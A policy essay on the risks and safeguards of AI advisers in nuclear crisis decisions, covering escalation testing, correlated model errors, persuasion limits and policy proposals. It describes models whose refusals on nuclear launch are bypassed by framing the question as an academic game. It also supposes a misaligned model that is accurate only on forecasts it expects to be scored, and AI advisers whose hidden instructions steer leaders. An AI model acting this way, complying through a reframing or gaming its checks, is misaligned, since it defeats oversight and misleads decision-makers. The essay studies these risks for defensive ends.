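The best-known remedy for one-sided advice is "multiple advocacy", which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972. Officials with different views argue in front of the president while a neutral manager, usually the national security adviser, makes sure they all have the information, staff and access they need. George thought it would work only if the advocates had roughly equal resources, the president took part, and there was time to argue. A ten-minute launch decision does not leave enough time for this kind of debate.

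AI could narrow the gap in resources between offices, because a small office with a good model can prepare as thorough a case as the Pentagon. But if every office builds its case from the same machine summary, advocates who disagree about what to do will all be misled by any error in that summary.

There is moderate evidence that good procedure leads to good outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth compared 19 crises that American presidents had faced and reported in 1987 that those handled with more procedural faults tended to end worse. David Welch objected that newer records showed more faults in Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis than they had counted, but they disputed this. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An AI that a leader has told to argue the other side is more like the devil's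 advocate.

Leaders can also read a random sample of the raw evidence. In the earlier example, a leader with time for only three of the ten reports read three alarming ones, because software had ranked them by urgency. If he had drawn three at random, the chance that all three were alarming would have been one in twelve. The sample has to come from the full pool, before software discards reports with low scores.

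Access to raw intelligence has its own risk, because a leader's staff can select from it too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Pentagon policy office went through old intelligence reports and briefed senior officials on a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the CIA did not accept. The Pentagon's inspector general later called this inappropriate.

A human-only channel would let an official reach the leader with information that no AI had sorted, summarised or translated. No government is publicly known to have one, and nobody has tested the idea. It is also hard to build, because machine-learning tools already do much of the first processing of American satellite images, as Austin Long of MIT notes in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). An ambassador's telephone call is easier to keep free of AI. One panelist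 at the February 2026 meeting described in the report valued such channels because diplomacy between people is slow enough to leave time for restraint.

A call to the adversary gives a leader evidence from outside their own system. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An adversary can also lie, and a leader who already expects an attack may take a denial as part of the plan.

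### A model that leans towards escalation

Governments can test a model before officials rely on it, but rare failures take many tests to find. If a model recommends nuclear use in none of 300 test crises, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to crises like those tested. Payne's games with deadlines showed how much a single change in the scenario can matter.

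The wording of a test also affects whether models refuse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a dispute between two invented countries over a resource. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A tester who saw only the refusals would have thought these models safe, but a staff officer could get around the refusals by calling his question an exercise.

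Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back when the possible harm is grave and poorly understood.

A simpler safeguard is to tell the model to be careful. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using Rivera and colleagues' wargame. One model, Mistral-7B, played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each condition ten times.

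They changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another made the model write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking its rivals. A third made it write down "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk".

| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
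|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on balancing risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Tension still rose in every version of the game, but the de-escalation instruction lowered the last day's score by 42%. It also cut nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per game to zero. That average amounts to only about six nuclear actions across the ten original games, and all of them may have occurred in one or two games.

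Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a few words of instruction can change a model's behaviour considerably, but it is weaker evidence about a real crisis. All eight countries received the instruction, so each also faced calmer rivals, whereas a government can instruct only its own model. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the restraint may have been surrender. They tested one small model, chosen because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. A lower temperature makes a model take its most likely choice more often, which helps if that choice is mild but makes escalation more reliable if it is not.

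Asking several models from different companies is a limited safeguard because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each misread one in five ambiguous reports. All three would misread the same report less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but could do so 20% of the time if their mistakes had the same cause. The leader would then see all three models agree on the wrong reading.

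The likely cause is similar training. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including the same histories of the Cold War, which cover crises that escalated far more than those that didn't. They hire raters to reward similar answers, and some train new models on the output of older ones. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection from the Australian National University, Sarah Logan writes that most of the text comes from the internet and is in English, and that intelligence agencies can't easily inspect what a supplier used. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, suggests in the same collection that defence ministries require access to training data in their contracts.

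An official who consults several AI models learns from their disagreement that the evidence is ambiguous, but he learns little from their agreement unless somebody has checked how often they are wrong together. A better second opinion would come from a source that makes different mistakes, such as an analyst who speaks the adversary's language and has read the original messages.

### Persuasion in conversation

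A leader's office could limit how much an AI adviser writes and how fast. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI was more persuasive than coached debaters without such limits and equally persuasive with them. That is an improvement if the alternative is an AI that outargues everybody in the room. The limits also deprive the leader of some useful information, and nobody has tested whether he would lift them during a crisis, when he most wanted answers.

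Labeling text as AI-written is a weaker safeguard. In 2025 Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans a policy message and told some of them that an AI had written it. Nearly all of that group believed the label, but the message changed their opinions as much as it did without one. A label on a machine-written summary is still useful because it prompts the next reader to look for the source, a prompt that readers of the report on the Chinese ship did not have.

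If a record were kept of what an AI told a leader, an aide could read it the next morning and find what the AI had left out. There is no direct evidence that this improves decisions. The closest evidence is a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. A president may not expect to answer to anyone, and could avoid being recorded by using a personal phone.

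Training seems to work best when people see the machine fail. Bahner and colleagues reported in 2008 that engineering students checked an automated aid more carefully if it had made mistakes during their training, though some still followed it when it was wrong. This agrees with Tao's false-alarm experiment, where people who had watched the AI fail launched no more often than people who had no AI. A nuclear exercise could include a few deliberate errors in the AI's briefing, followed by a discussion of who noticed them.

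Erskine recommends teaching leaders that such systems produce guesses from data, and designing the systems so that users don't mistake them for responsible agents, for instance by building in warnings. The teaching is sensible, but warnings have a poor record. Telling people that their writing assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions. In another brief, Paul Lushenko reports that officers at two American war colleges trusted AI more when it came with human oversight and outside regulation. Safeguards can therefore make users less careful. A leader who hears that experts have tested his system, that its conversations are recorded and that three models agree may see little reason to check it himself.

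The American military vets the people who handle nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the programme should take account of AI, given the reported cases of people whose behaviour changed after long exchanges with chatbots. That could help with officers and aides, but not with the president, whom the programme does not cover.

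### Slow distortion

A government could have a small team write its threat estimate without using AI or seeing the AI-assisted version. In the earlier example of an 8% slant every quarter, the gap between the two estimates might pass for an ordinary difference of opinion after two years, but it would be hard to ignore after five. The team's estimate would also depend on who was chosen to write it, as it did when hawks were chosen for Team B.

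The comparison works only as long as the team keeps its skills. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But an agency that keeps one team away from AI as a check should expect its other analysts to get worse at working without it.

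An agency can check an AI system without relying on anyone's opinion by scoring its forecasts against what happened. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in 2014 and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious, which shows that an agency can score secret work. Nuclear attacks are too rare to score, but an agency can ask its system about smaller events, such as whether a brigade will leave its garrison this month. If the system gives a 20% chance to each of 60 such events and only three happen, the chance of a result that low through luck alone is about one in 1,000. However, a system could be accurate about brigades and still exaggerate the chance of war. A misaligned model that could identify which forecasts would be scored might be accurate only on those.

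Tracing each claim to its source would stop one intercepted message from being counted as five pieces of evidence. American intelligence agencies already have to cite sources in their reports, but citations added by software need checking. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences written by four AI search engines. Newer systems probably do better. But tracing would not reveal reassuring intelligence that the software had left out of a report.

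### What the policy proposals cover

Most official promises concern the launch decision. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), a think tank founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project, concluded that the US government had no guidance for managing AI in nuclear command and control. It added that nobody had tested the claimed benefits of AI, such as greater stability, against the alternatives. The think tank has since made many proposals.

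The 2026 report comes closest to the subject of advice, listing "advice for the President" among the ways AI could enter the nuclear system. Participants thought decision support could carry extreme risks. The report recommends that the United States define tightly bounded roles for decision-support tools, avoid designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis, and test the whole team of humans and AI instead of the model alone. It also recommends "firebreaks", so that a tool approved for sorting images can't gradually start recommending options without a new review. In May, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) added recommendations for independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the system, both for military decision support and for systems close to nuclear ones.

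These proposals don't specify where the boundary lies, and Long describes how gradual the change could be. The president's options now sit in a binder known as the Black Book. Its pages could move to a tablet, which could then link to databases, offer information the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable and probably riskier than the one before. Based on the argument in the earlier sections, the most important step is when the software begins to guess what the president wants, because from then on it selects the evidence he sees, even if it recommends nothing.

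In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on all nuclear-armed countries to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, says that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because AI could influence how decision-makers interpret warnings, judge intentions and evaluate options. She also points out that past reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed, which may no longer hold. A review with that scope could cover the briefings a leader reads, but reviewers would struggle to assess a model that its maker updates every few weeks. They would also have to read "inadvertent" broadly to cover a strike ordered by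 a deceived president, because that order would still be authorised.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants nuclear powers to publish their doctrines on AI, to use it to support decisions without speeding them up, and to strengthen crisis communication channels that deal with AI. The European Leadership Network (2026) has drafted a self-assessment framework that considers AI together with deepfakes, cyber operations and three other technologies. This makes sense because a fake video is more dangerous when another system seems to confirm it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues for judging AI's risks within a country's wider nuclear posture. An error in an AI summary is worse in a state that plans to launch on warning than in one that plans to wait.

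Several of these proposals therefore cover advice that passes through official systems. None deals with a leader who asks a commercial chatbot in private, which is the form of AI advice that leaders have admitted to using.

### The case for a restraining adviser

AI advice might also make leaders more cautious, although the safeguards so far treat it as a hazard. The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make this case in their brief for Erskine. Their central idea is "security dilemma sensibility". A leader has it if he is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognises that his own actions may have caused that fear. Leaders often lack it because their own intentions seem obvious to them, and they assume the enemy can see those intentions too.

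Wheeler and Holmes think an AI could help by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss, and they use the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer as thought experiments. An AI has no pride, fatigue or personal losses from earlier wars. When a president sees missile launchers leaving their garrisons, it could prompt him to consider whether they are responding to what his own bombers did the day before. Wheeler and Holmes don't want AI to replace people. According to Scimex's summary of their research, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, it can't feel fear or trust. They think direct contact between leaders builds trust in a way no machine can.

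Some experiments outside the nuclear field support the case that AI advice could restrain leaders. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI draft statements of common ground for groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The same year Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

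This would help soonest with rumours. An AI could have told Pakistan's defence minister in seconds that the Israeli minister in the 2016 headline had left office months earlier. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes similar uses in early warning. Software can compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and can detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, which has caused several past false alarms. Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with that of the partly automated system in use now. Such checks could also provide the extra time that Messmer hopes for.

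AI could also help leaders before a crisis begins. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay, a guest contributor to the London defence think tank, describes giving a language model doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, then running it hundreds of times through imagined wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when a country was about to lose a conventional campaign, not when its survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely won the war. Keay doesn't present these results as predictions. He thinks the simulations are useful because they show leaders many ways a crisis could unfold, while nuclear strategy rests on a handful of real crises and a few wargames. A president who had seen limited strikes mostly end in stalemate in such simulations might be harder to persuade to order one.

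### When calm advice fails

Thought experiments about past crises benefit from hindsight. An AI in Washington in 1983 would have relied on American reports for evidence of Soviet fears, and those reports mostly treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda. In September 1962, its sources would have included the judgment that missiles in Cuba were incompatible with Soviet policy. It might have produced better questions than the analysts did, but from the same poor evidence. A fair test would give a model only the documents available at the time and see whether it assessed the adversary's fear more accurately than officials did. The model's training data would also have to exclude how the crisis ended, and such models are hard to find now.

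Keay's results raise a similar problem. His tabletop exercises agreed with the simulations, but he had used insights from such exercises to design the simulations, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The finding that nuclear use usually stays limited could also make a strike seem less frightening, and a leader who expects limited retaliation has a lower threshold for striking.

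Models have also shown little skill at offering concessions, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Payne's models never offered one, but his rules penalized concessions, so this is only weak evidence against using models as advisers.

The larger difficulty is that an AI that can calm a leader can also inflame him. Elbaum and Panter needed fewer than 50 words to make their model milder, and somebody with the same access could presumably make it harsher with about as many. An adviser that can identify what an adversary fears can suggest a gesture to reassure him or the threat that will frighten him most. The benefits of a persuasive adviser therefore depend on who controls its instructions and whether anyone else can read them.

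A hidden instruction to restrain the leader would also be manipulation, at least if the AI obeyed it by leaving out alarming reports. It could also backfire, because a president who discovered during a crisis that his staff had set up his AI adviser to hold him back would have reason to ignore the AI, and perhaps the staff too. An open instruction would avoid this, but the adversary might learn of it and press harder, believing that the AI always advises backing down.

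Distrust can also do harm. Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 40%, and a reliable system issues a warning that is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. He should now put the chance at 87%. If he has been trained to treat such warnings as only twice as likely, he will put it at 57%. He would then not strike first, which may be good, but he might also fail to send submarines to sea, move his deputy out of the capital or telephone the other side.

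A country whose nuclear forces would survive an attack can doubt a warning more safely than a country with a few missiles in known places. The second country's leader has more to lose from both a false alarm and an ignored true one. Better training would teach leaders when to trust an AI system's warnings, and scored forecasts could help by showing how often its past warnings about smaller events came true.
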